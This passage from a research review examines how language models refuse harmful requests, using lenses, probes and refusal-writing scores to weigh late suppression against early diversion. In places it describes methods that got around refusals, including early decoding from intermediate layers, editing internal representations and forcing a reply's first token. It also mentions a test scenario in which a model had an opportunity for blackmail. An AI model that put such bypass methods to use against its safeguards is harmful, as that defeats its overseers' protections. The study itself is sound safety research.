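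The most explicit borrowing from Logan and Cowan is *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026), which applies "inhibitory deliberation" to mathematics problems and cites the 1984 paper as background. One model writes a short answer. A trained controller then estimates how much a slower reasoning model would improve on it, subtracts a penalty for the extra computing, and suppresses the answer if the result reaches a threshold. On 5,000 test problems, the controller suppressed 8.2% of answers, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. Suppressing the same number at random lowered accuracy to 46.76%. The slower model corrected 111 wrong answers, but the net gain was only 51, so it must also have replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones.

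He and Feng call their framing a computational analogy. Their system is a reasonable illustration of late suppression built deliberately, and anyone can read the suppressed answer. It isn't a race, because the controller starts only when the short answer is complete.

### Predictions that separate the three accounts

The interactive race corresponds naturally to late suppression, since in both a stop process pushes down a response that is already building. Early diversion corresponds to the blocked-input model, provided the block comes before the answer has gained any support. In the psychologists' equations, activation leaks away when its input stops, but in the residual stream, what one layer adds stays until another layer cancels it. If an answer only lost its input, its score should therefore level off (ignoring the rescaling before the output step), and a clear fall would suggest that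 something had pushed it down.

| Test during a refusal | Late suppression | Early diversion | Response selection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer's own score up the layers | Rises, then falls | Never rises | Rises and need not fall | Harmless questions with a tempting wrong answer; unrelated words |
| Remove the late components that produce the refusal | Releases the answer already present in the middle layers | Releases no ready answer | Releases the answer already present | Removal of as many other late components |
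| Compare requests whose answers have stronger or weaker support | More failures when support is stronger | Little or no relation | More failures when support is stronger | Equal harm recognition |

Only the first test can separate all three accounts, and it is easy to get wrong. It must track content specific to the answer, not a generic opening such as "The" or "To". In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which used questions on hazardous subjects, those were the most common first words when Llama 3.1 8B didn't refuse (31.2% and 28.2%).

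The question format also matters. In the same work, the correct letter rose sharply in the middle layers when the questions were multiple choice, while refusal built up gradually when they were open-ended. A multiple-choice test could therefore detect an answer that would never have formed in ordinary conversation.

Answers also rise and fall when no safeguard is involved. Asked for the capital of a state whose largest city is somewhere else, such as Illinois, OLMo 2 13B favoured the wrong city in its intermediate layers and the right one later. Hu and colleagues measure such reversals with a "change of mind" score. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one at layer ℓ, and let $m$ be its lowest value. Then

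$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & m \ge 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & m < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the difference drops to −3 in the middle layers and ends at +5, the score is 3. These were base models, so refusal training can't explain the reversal. Nobody could attribute a harmful answer's fall to a safeguard unless it fell more steeply than "Chicago" does.

Even a large change-of-mind score wouldn't be enough, because it tracks a difference rather than the answer's own score. Researchers also need to compare the answer's score with those of unrelated words, in case a layer shifts every score at once. Weng and colleagues built this kind of control for refusal words. For each type of module, they divided the push towards refusal by the median push towards 16 substitute vocabularies of the same size. A ratio near one means the push isn't specific to refusal. The same method should work for answer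 words.

For the removal test, researchers would need to record what the middle layers contain before they intervene. Otherwise they might mistake a new answer, generated after the intervention, for a suppressed one that the intervention released. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. A forum post, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, reports that no single layer of Llama 3.1 8B is necessary for refusal, so a layer could take part in suppression and still make no visible difference when removed.

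Matching requests for harm recognition may not be enough in the third test. Multilingual models often comply with requests in less widely used languages that they refuse in English. Yet in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the middle layers of Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model, represented harm in almost the same way in English and in Indian languages. Failures can evidently vary because of the link between recognition and refusal, however strong the competing answer is. The other tests could also mislead, because late layers may write out a refusal that earlier layers have already decided, as the paper's title describes.

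*The prefill mandate*, a forum post about Gemma 3 27B, suggests that the model largely settles on refusal while it reads the prompt, with no continuous suppression afterwards. This seems to fit early diversion, but it does not rule out late suppression. Reading the prompt includes a full pass through the layers at its last token, which produces the first word of the reply, and late suppression could happen during that pass.

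*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Groups of features linked to legal and moral evaluation were more active in the successes, and groups linked to concrete actions were more active in the failures. Sun, Lu and colleagues attribute failed refusals to a breakdown in behavioural control rather than a failure to represent harm. That may be right, but a model that is writing out instructions will have instruction-related features active anyway. The comparison doesn't show whether those features rose and fell during successful refusals.

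### Telling a model not to mention something

Most behavioural work on inhibition in language models uses instructions, but suppressing a word on instruction differs from trained refusal. "Do not mention white bears" puts white bears into the prompt, and the model has to keep track of them to comply. When a model refuses a request, no instruction specifies which answer to avoid. Traces of a forbidden word in a model told to avoid it are therefore poor evidence that a refusing model contains a harmful answer.

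People who try not to think of a white bear may find it comes to mind more easily, an effect known as ironic rebound. The example comes from a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in nine open models with 5,000 prompts. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word, and followed this with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word. It was generally higher soon after the instruction than after the longest distracting passages. Related text produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse.

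Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads to see which ones mattered. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the forbidden word. Those in layers 8 to 16 had effects in both directions, with rebound emerging, and those from layer 20 upwards had smaller effects. This is roughly the opposite of the order that late suppression would predict. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

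The rebound may occur simply because the instruction mentions the forbidden word. Any word becomes more likely just after it has appeared in a text. The neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) added a condition that comes closer to doing so. Its 680 prompts covered 17 concepts. Some prompts asked only for a description of a scene such as the Arctic, while others also told the model to include a white bear or not to mention one. Probes recovered the concept best when the model had to include it, somewhat less well when the model had to avoid it, and much less well when the prompt left it out. If there were true rebound, probes would have recovered the concept best when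 the model had to avoid it, and the researchers say they did not consistently find this. The study is only a partial replication. The comparison is also imperfect, since a model told to include a white bear has a reason to prepare the words. A prompt that mentions the bear in passing would be a cleaner control.

In Llama 3.1 8B, information about the forbidden concept at the last token of the text peaked in about the first four of 32 layers and then declined. The rise comes so early that it probably reflects the model reading the instruction. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the information persisted through nearly all the layers, as expected if the average includes the forbidden word itself.

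On average, attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower when the model was avoiding the concept than when it was including it, although some heads in the middle layers showed the opposite pattern. The instruction reduced explicit mentions to zero, compared with 10% when the prompt never raised the concept. The replies were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts without it, by 0.23 standard deviations.

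Instructions can also fail almost completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode switched off, still wrote out visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across five models, stricter instructions to give only the answer reduced visible reasoning but also cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The suppressed reasoning had been helping the models answer correctly, which makes suppressing it an odd analogy for refusal.

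### Overriding a familiar response

In the classic Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed, and the word gets in the way. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the idea to word meanings. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and "hospital" is the familiar competitor. A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". Interference is the loss in the right answer's advantage:

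$$\text{interference} = \left[\log \frac{P(\text{forest})}{P(\text{hospital})}\right]_{\text{class}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{forest})}{P(\text{hospital})}\right]_{\text{doctor}}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.78 − 8.03, or 8.75. Even with "doctor", the model favoured "forest" by about 3,000 to one, so an accuracy score would not have shown the interference. The average difference for each of the 11 models tested ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar meaning reduced the odds of the right answer by a factor of roughly 4 to 15.

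Interference grew with the strength of the competitor, which Wang measured separately with prompts that contained no redefinition. This is the pattern in the third row of the table of predictions, here with harmless words. It held for three kinds of redefinition but not for antonyms, such as "small" defined as "big". The result fits suppression and response selection equally well. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) created a competing habit within the prompt by using a run of multiple-choice questions that all had the same correct option. Models were more likely to repeat that option wrongly when the habit had been reinforced more strongly.

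Wang also changed the internal states of five small models as they processed the antonym prompts. Copying in the states from the control prompt at three words restored 92% to 106% of the lost advantage. When one of the three states came from a different item, the competitor's score still fell, but the right answer's score fell much further than it had with the matching state. Lowering a competitor's score therefore doesn't restore an answer whose own score has also fallen, so anyone who removes a refusal to see what was behind it should track the answer's score as well as the refusal's.

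*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison with people. It tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In its Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour. When word and label agreed, models scored .926 and people .976. When they conflicted, models fell to .555 and people only to .925. Models gave the distracting word on 37.6% of conflicting trials, compared with 4.2% for people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better, and their extra interference of .043 was not clearly different from zero.

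Results also depend on how researchers turn a task into text. In the flanker task, people respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used letters that each called for one of two keys. When the neighbours conflicted, models scored 40% to 60%, which is about chance level. People typically score 93% to 96%. Hou and colleagues used text arrows, and across all their models the extra interference was small and not statistically reliable.

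Their go/no-go task looks closest to refusal, because the model must answer "PRESS" for one colour and "WITHHOLD" for any other. Models wrongly pressed on 25.4% of no-go trials and people on 21.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The nine largest models made no such errors. But "WITHHOLD" is itself a response, and the text version has no time limit to rush a model into pressing. A perfect score shows that these models can apply a rule about colours, which they could do without ever starting to press.

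## Reading words out of the intermediate layers

The text of a refusal doesn't show whether the model started to form an answer, but researchers can look for one inside the model. They use lenses, which turn the vector at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words, as if that layer were the last. The three lenses in common use can produce very different lists for the same refusal.

### From a vector to a list of words

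The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest. It applies the model's output step, including the rescaling, to the vector at layer ℓ:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ holds the directions $u_w$ of all the tokens. Leaving the rescaling aside, the change in a word's score from one layer to the next is that layer's own contribution:

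$$u_w \cdot h_\ell - u_w \cdot h_{\ell-1} = u_w \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

If an answer word's score falls by 2 at layer 30, the drop comes from what layer 30 added. This makes the logit lens well suited to checking whether an answer's score rises and then falls across layers. But the method assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the final layer, which is roughly true near the output and much less true in earlier layers.

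Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah".

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$:

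$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Researchers fit the correction so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This assumes that the best translation of a middle layer is the one that best predicts the model's output. The assumption fails whenever the middle layers contain something the model won't output. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards and skipped "Mars". In roughly the first third of the network, its matrix hardly changed the vector. Its better predictions there came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

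This is a serious flaw for studying refusals. Suppose signs of danger in a request reliably predict "I apologize". A tuned lens fitted on enough refusals would learn to show "I" as soon as the danger was detectable, even if the same vector also contained the beginnings of an answer, so late suppression would look like early diversion.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced. Imagine changing the vector at layer ℓ and position $t$ very slightly, then recording how the final vector changes at that position and at every later position $t'$. The matrix of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, then applied the average to the vector they wanted to read:

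$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The J-lens lists the words that a state would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. It assumes that the effect of a tiny change to the state, measured on ordinary text, is a good guide to the effect of the whole state in the prompt being studied.

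The averaging probably helps find blocked answers. Ordinary text contains few refusals, so the average should include little of whatever blocks an answer during a refusal, and a blocked word could still appear in the readout. But $J_\ell$ differs from layer to layer, so a word's J-lens score can fall from one layer to the next even if no module suppressed the word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because the states that best predicted the output weren't the ones that best revealed the steps towards it.

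### An invented refusal, layer by layer

Suppose a 40-layer model declines to write the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement. The logit-lens scores below are invented. They are for the position just before the reply starts, and each word is a single token. "Sparkling" would open the advertisement, "I" opens the refusal, and "Tuesday" is an unrelated word for comparison.

| Layer | "toxic" | "Sparkling" | "I" | "Tuesday" |
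|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 32 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Nothing is readable at layer 8, but the topic is clear at layer 16. At layer 24 "Sparkling" leads "I" by 3 points, so a model that stopped there would be about 20 times as likely to start the advertisement as the refusal. By layer 40 "I" leads by 9 points, or about 8,100 to 1. "Sparkling" has lost 6 points while "Tuesday" hasn't moved, so the upper layers must have lowered the score of "Sparkling" specifically. Late suppression predicts this pattern. Under early diversion "Sparkling" would have stayed close to "Tuesday", and under response selection it could have kept its score of 9.

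But "toxic" has also lost 6 points, and a safeguard would not need to block a word that the refusal may use. Perhaps the upper layers simply remove whatever the middle layers were using. If "Sparkling" had stayed at 9, "I" would still have been about 20 times as likely, so even a real fall in the answer's score might not have decided the outcome.

Ranks would not have shown most of this. "Sparkling" would have dropped from first place to second even if its score had never fallen. A tuned lens might have shown "I" from layer 16 onwards and no sign of the advertisement.

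### Early decoding

Early decoding in effect outputs the token that the logit lens reads from an intermediate layer. In the 2024 experiments by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, described earlier, the first token of the reply came from an intermediate layer and the full model generated the rest.

In their main experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave the 40-layer Llama 2 13B chat 100 requests that another model had reworded to make the harmful purpose less obvious. The model that reworded the requests also judged whether each reply started to answer or showed willingness to. The response rate was 39% with no intervention and 40% with early decoding from layer 25, the best single layer. When they counted a request as answered if early decoding worked from any layer above 13, the rate was 55%. They concluded that safeguards in different layers stop different requests.

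The result for layer 25 is hard to reconcile with late suppression of a finished answer. Skipping the top 15 layers raised the response rate by one percentage point. If those layers had been suppressing answers that were ready at layer 25, skipping them should have raised the rate much more.

The 55% figure has a different problem, which is the number of attempts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested every other layer, so each request had 13 chances to succeed. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much this matters. Suppose that early decoding left the 39 successes alone and gave each of the other 61 requests an independent 2.3% chance of success at every layer. Then

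$$39 + 61 \times \bigl(1 - 0.977^{13}\bigr) \approx 55$$

and a typical single layer would give 39 + 61 × 0.023, or about 40. This comes out at both of the reported figures without any stored answers, and without any layer that specialises in particular requests. Neighbouring layers surely don't behave independently, so the calculation is no model of what happened. But the gap between 40% and 55% doesn't by itself require the explanation that Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave.

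The rating method adds to the doubt. A reply counted as a success if it sounded willing, even if it contained nothing harmful. Human raters given the same task agreed with each other only moderately (0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In a separate experiment that used human raters throughout, Ghandeharioun and colleagues selected 169 requests that Llama 2 13B had refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B, another open model, had refused. They then took the first token from each of layers 1 to 5. Raters judged more of the resulting replies harmful than before, especially for Vicuna, and also judged more of them uninformative.

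These layers are in the bottom eighth of the network. At that depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful words, and the vector at the first layer contains little beyond the identity of the current token. A harmful answer could hardly have formed there. More likely, early decoding produced an odd first token that diverted the model from its usual refusal, and the full model then composed the answer from scratch. Since safety training works mainly on the opening tokens of a reply, changing the first one could easily be enough to prevent a refusal.

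Two sample replies in the raters' instructions illustrate this. One opens with the fragment "tery" and goes straight into a numbered answer. The other opens with the stray word "publicly" but then refuses.

Researchers could settle the matter with a control. They would force the model to begin its replies to the same requests with an arbitrary word, once for each layer tested, and see whether early decoding released more answers than this did. They would also check whether the first tokens from early decoding were specific to the harmful answer or could begin any willing reply.

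Another result from the same study arguably fits early diversion better. Changing the model's internal representation of the user at layer 13 alone raised the response rate to just over half, nearly as high as all the early-decoding attempts combined. The change also led the model to describe the requests as more innocent. How the middle layers represent a request therefore seems to affect whether a refusal starts at all, although a safeguard nearer the output could also rely on the same representation.

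### What the J-lens found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the model's depth. Up to about layer 38, J-lens readouts were mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, they showed concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switched to the word the model was about to produce.

Layer 38 also stood out in an experiment that didn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to the state for one country or the other, as though it now represented a single interpretation of the input.

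If a suppressed answer exists, the J-lens should show it in the middle band. But almost anything in that band disappears before the output. In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, but in the final layers it was replaced by "edly", the rest of the word being copied. There was no safety reason to block "orange". As with "Chicago" and the state capitals, a harmful word that disappears in the final layers during a refusal might not have been blocked either.

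Timing is another difficulty for late suppression. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In the J-lens, 21 reached first place around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later, but 49 got there only in the final layers. An answer that takes several steps may not exist until few layers remain to suppress it. Late suppression is therefore more plausible for answers a model can retrieve quickly.

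Harm recognition can appear much sooner, while the model is still reading the request. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference across ten prompts in which users described hazards without noticing them. The base model wrote similar replies, but signs of concern tended to appear only after it had begun replying.

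Early diversion requires the model to recognise harm early enough to redirect the computation, and here it does so many tokens before the reply. That makes early diversion more plausible, though late suppression could still happen at the first token of the reply. The Tylenol prompts also called for a warning rather than a refusal. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a readout from an outright refusal of a harmful request, which would be the most useful evidence for choosing between the hypotheses.

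### Concepts a model has to avoid

The white-bear experiments described earlier couldn't separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues included a control for this. They had the model copy an unrelated sentence, and in the prompt they told it to think about a concept, told it not to, called the concept irrelevant, or just mentioned it. The concept appeared in the middle layers about as often when it was forbidden as when it was just mentioned, so the prohibition did little to suppress it and showed no clear sign of strengthening it. The concept appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant.

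In another test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept ranked among the top five words somewhere in the copied sentence on nearly every trial. "Damn" also appeared on 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" on 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the words might instead be a response to the instruction, whether or not the suppression failed.

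The model copied the sentence perfectly every time, so a forbidden concept was active in the middle layers but did not appear in the output. Late suppression isn't needed to explain this, because the sentence being copied already determined each next word and "bridge" was never a likely output.

A smaller experiment in an appendix comes closer to active suppression. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a country the sentence was *not* describing. Then they removed the J-lens direction for the implied concept (here, "France") from one band of layers at a time.

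Removing the direction for "France" from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 barely affected how well the model could name France when asked to, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction for a different country had a much smaller effect. Apparently the model needs an early representation of "France" to avoid saying it.

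This is good evidence that a language model can actively suppress a word. It also calls for caution in reading the middle layers of a refusal, because a dangerous word there may be part of the process that stops the answer rather than the one that produces it. Removing the word should weaken the refusal if the word helps the model avoid the answer. If the word is instead part of a prepared answer, removing it should leave less of that answer to release. However, the experiment tested whether a model could avoid a word on instruction and did not test trained refusals.

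### Why a likely word isn't a planned answer

The J-lens shows a model's disposition to say a word, which is much weaker than a plan to say it, partly because the lens counts later words as well as the next one. A model that explains its refusal may well mention toxic gas, so a model preparing such a refusal is disposed to say "toxic".

Association can also put words into a readout. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more animals, nearly all of the 80 on the list appeared, including those the model hadn't read yet. A request about a weapon could presumably bring up related weapon words in the same way, without the model having prepared any instructions.

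The intermediate layers also have limited room for a detailed plan. When the words on a list were unrelated, only one or two were present at any one layer. If a model had begun to form a long harmful answer, the J-lens would probably show only its gist. The J-lens also doesn't show how the words fit together, so "bleach", "mix" and "never" could come from an instruction or a warning.

The intermediate layers do sometimes contain real plans, though. After a line ending in "night", the model had "fight" active before it started the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model must have been using the planned ending to choose what led up to it.

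In another set of seven prompts, the user asked the model to choose something from a category and not reveal it yet. The answer it later gave was typically at or near the top of the J-lens readout while the model was still reading the request. A model can evidently hold an answer that it isn't saying, and the J-lens can find it. But the user had asked the model to choose an answer, and seven harmless prompts are weak evidence of how a model handles a harmful one.

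The rhyme experiment suggests a stronger test for refusals. Researchers could look for a word that belongs to the harmful answer but not to the request or a likely refusal, such as a slogan for the advertisement, then swap it for another word and disable the refusal. If the resulting advertisement used the new slogan, the model had probably already been preparing the advertisement. If the swap made no difference, the model more likely began writing it only after the refusal was disabled.

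### How far to trust the J-lens

An outside researcher publicly reviewed the J-lens at Anthropic's invitation and reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer was favourable, but judged the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them and called for more data on false alarms. The reviewer also attributed most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its counting of later words, since a version that counts only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate steps. The logit lens, which is older and simpler, may therefore be nearly as good for finding what the first token of a reply would have been.

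In an independent test on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. This result counts less against the J-lens because Gurnee and colleagues had already found it worst at that task in a far larger model. But it also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The test didn't cover intermediate steps in reasoning, so it doesn't refute the main claims about Claude, but it suggests that the J-lens may not work on small models. It also showed that, when lenses are compared, a readout full of commas and other common tokens can score well without revealing anything.

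The J-lens can name only concepts that can be written as a single token. In a scenario where the model had an opportunity for blackmail, the readout contained "black", and a person had to guess the rest. Many chemical names and technical terms also take several tokens, so the most specific parts of a harmful answer are likely to be the hardest to read. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to handle words of more than one token. It averages the model's states over passages that stop just before a chosen word. This lens read "blackmail" correctly, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the model's eventual output instead of the intermediate content.

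A model can also use information that never appears in the readout. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens, except when the prompt asked for the length outright. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that well-practised behaviour can bypass the states that the lens reads, and models practise refusing obviously harmful requests a great deal. A readout with no trace of an answer would therefore be only weak evidence that the model had never formed one.

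## Measuring where harm is recognised and where refusal is written

Researchers usually look for harmfulness with a probe instead of a lens, because it isn't a word the model is about to output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites 2017 work by Alain and Bengio as an influential early example of probing.

To probe layer 10 for harmfulness, researchers record the vector $h$ at that layer for a set of harmful and harmless requests. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

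$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the others. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They test the probe on requests that it was not fitted on, and usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher value than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

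### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A high AUC means that a classifier can extract the information, but later layers may never extract it. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final-layer states for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but changing those states had little effect on the model's answer. Changing the middle-layer states for the same parts did alter the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

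A probe can also detect harmfulness accurately at a point in the model that does not determine whether it refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, a language model that uses another mechanism instead of attention. A probe on one component of that mechanism reached an AUC of 0.95, yet the component did not control refusal. In *SafeDepth*, a probe at layer 16 reached 0.946, but skipping or running a single later layer could still switch the model between refusing and complying.

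Probes can also learn the wrong property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports harmfulness probes whose accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The probes had apparently learned surface patterns in the wording. Probe results are therefore much more convincing when the harmful and harmless requests are closely matched.

### Two scores for refusal

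Weng and colleagues wanted to measure harm recognition and refusal separately in each module. They compared 18 base models with "post-trained" versions, which developers had trained further. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure. They trained probes on 70 of the pairs and tested them on the other 30 to measure how well the output of each attention or MLP module separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

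For refusal, Weng and colleagues used the logit lens with two lists of eight words. The refusal list $\mathcal{R}$ includes "I", "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance list $\mathcal{C}$ includes "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". If $z_w(h)$ is the logit-lens score of word $w$ in state $h$, the refusal evidence score is

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

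This is the logarithm of the odds that the next word would come from the refusal list rather than the compliance list if the model stopped at that state. The refusal writing score of a module is the change it makes to those odds. For the attention and MLP modules of layer ℓ,

$$\text{RWS}^A_\ell = \text{RES}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell) - \text{RES}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$\text{RWS}^M_\ell = \text{RES}(h_\ell) - \text{RES}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)$$

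A module might push towards "I" whether or not the request is harmful. To correct for this, Weng and colleagues subtract the module's average writing score on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, and call the difference ΔRWS.

Here is an invented example for one MLP module near the top of a model. Each list contains one word, so RES is the score of "I" minus the score of "Here".

| Request | "I", before and after | "Here", before and after | RES, before and after | RWS |
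|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4, 7 | 6, 5 | −2, 2 | 4 |
| Harmless | 3, 4 | 6, 6 | −3, −2 | 1 |

On the harmful request, "Here" was about seven times as likely as "I" before the module acted. Afterwards, "I" was about seven times as likely as "Here". ΔRWS is 4 − 1 = 3.

### What post-training changes

Harmful requests could already be distinguished from harmless ones using base models' internal activations, and post-training did not systematically improve this. Averaged over layers, attention outputs separated the two kinds of request better than MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream made harm easier to decode from it, while adding the MLP outputs made almost no difference or made it slightly harder.

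Refusal writing changed much more. The total for MLP modules rose in all 18 pairs, while the total for attention rose in 12. The MLP total was larger than the attention total in every post-trained model.

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Cancellation, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Cancellation, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
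| Specificity to refusal words, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity to refusal words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

Cancellation is the total push away from refusal divided by the total push towards it. In the base models, for every unit that some MLP modules added towards refusal, others took away 0.78. After post-training, they took away 0.32. Attention modules still took away slightly more than they added. Specificity, the comparison with substitute vocabularies described earlier, rose in all 18 pairs for both kinds of module. A specificity of 1 means no preference for refusal words.

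Weng and colleagues also checked that harm recognition is connected to refusal writing. Swapping attention outputs between matched harmful and harmless requests shifted the final refusal score in the expected direction. In three models, restoring the original MLP outputs in some later layers removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of that shift, while restoring the attention outputs in the same layers removed at most 19.2%. In reasoning models, strong refusal writing appears when the visible answer starts, not during the reasoning before it.

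### Does the measurement favour late layers?

A score based on output words is likely to be highest near the output. Suppose a middle layer determines the refusal and represents it in some internal form, which a late layer then converts into the word "I". The logit lens would give the middle layer a writing score of about zero and attribute the whole refusal to the late layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that in GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens was biased towards some words until the very end of the network.

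Answers other than refusals also appear late. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) examined a model answering "True" or "False", sometimes under instructions to lie. Attention modules before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the choice of word, and most of the direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The researchers suspected that the later layers were mainly writing out a response the model had prepared in earlier layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers past the middle change the residual stream much less, relative to its size, than earlier layers do, except for the last few. Those last few layers would probably write strongly for any kind of reply.

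This problem with the lens in the middle layers doesn't affect the sum of the writing scores. Each score is a difference between neighbouring states, so the scores of all the modules add up to RES at the top of the network minus RES at the bottom. The problem can still affect how that total is divided among layers and between attention and MLP modules, and the claim about depth depends on that division.

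If the lens pushed all writing towards the final layers, base models should show it too, but their final quarter of layers had 23% of the positive writing, about what an even spread would give. But base models don't have much refusal to write. With a cancellation of 0.78, much of their positive writing may be noise, which could easily be spread evenly. They aren't a refusal-free baseline either, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models refuse some harmful requests.

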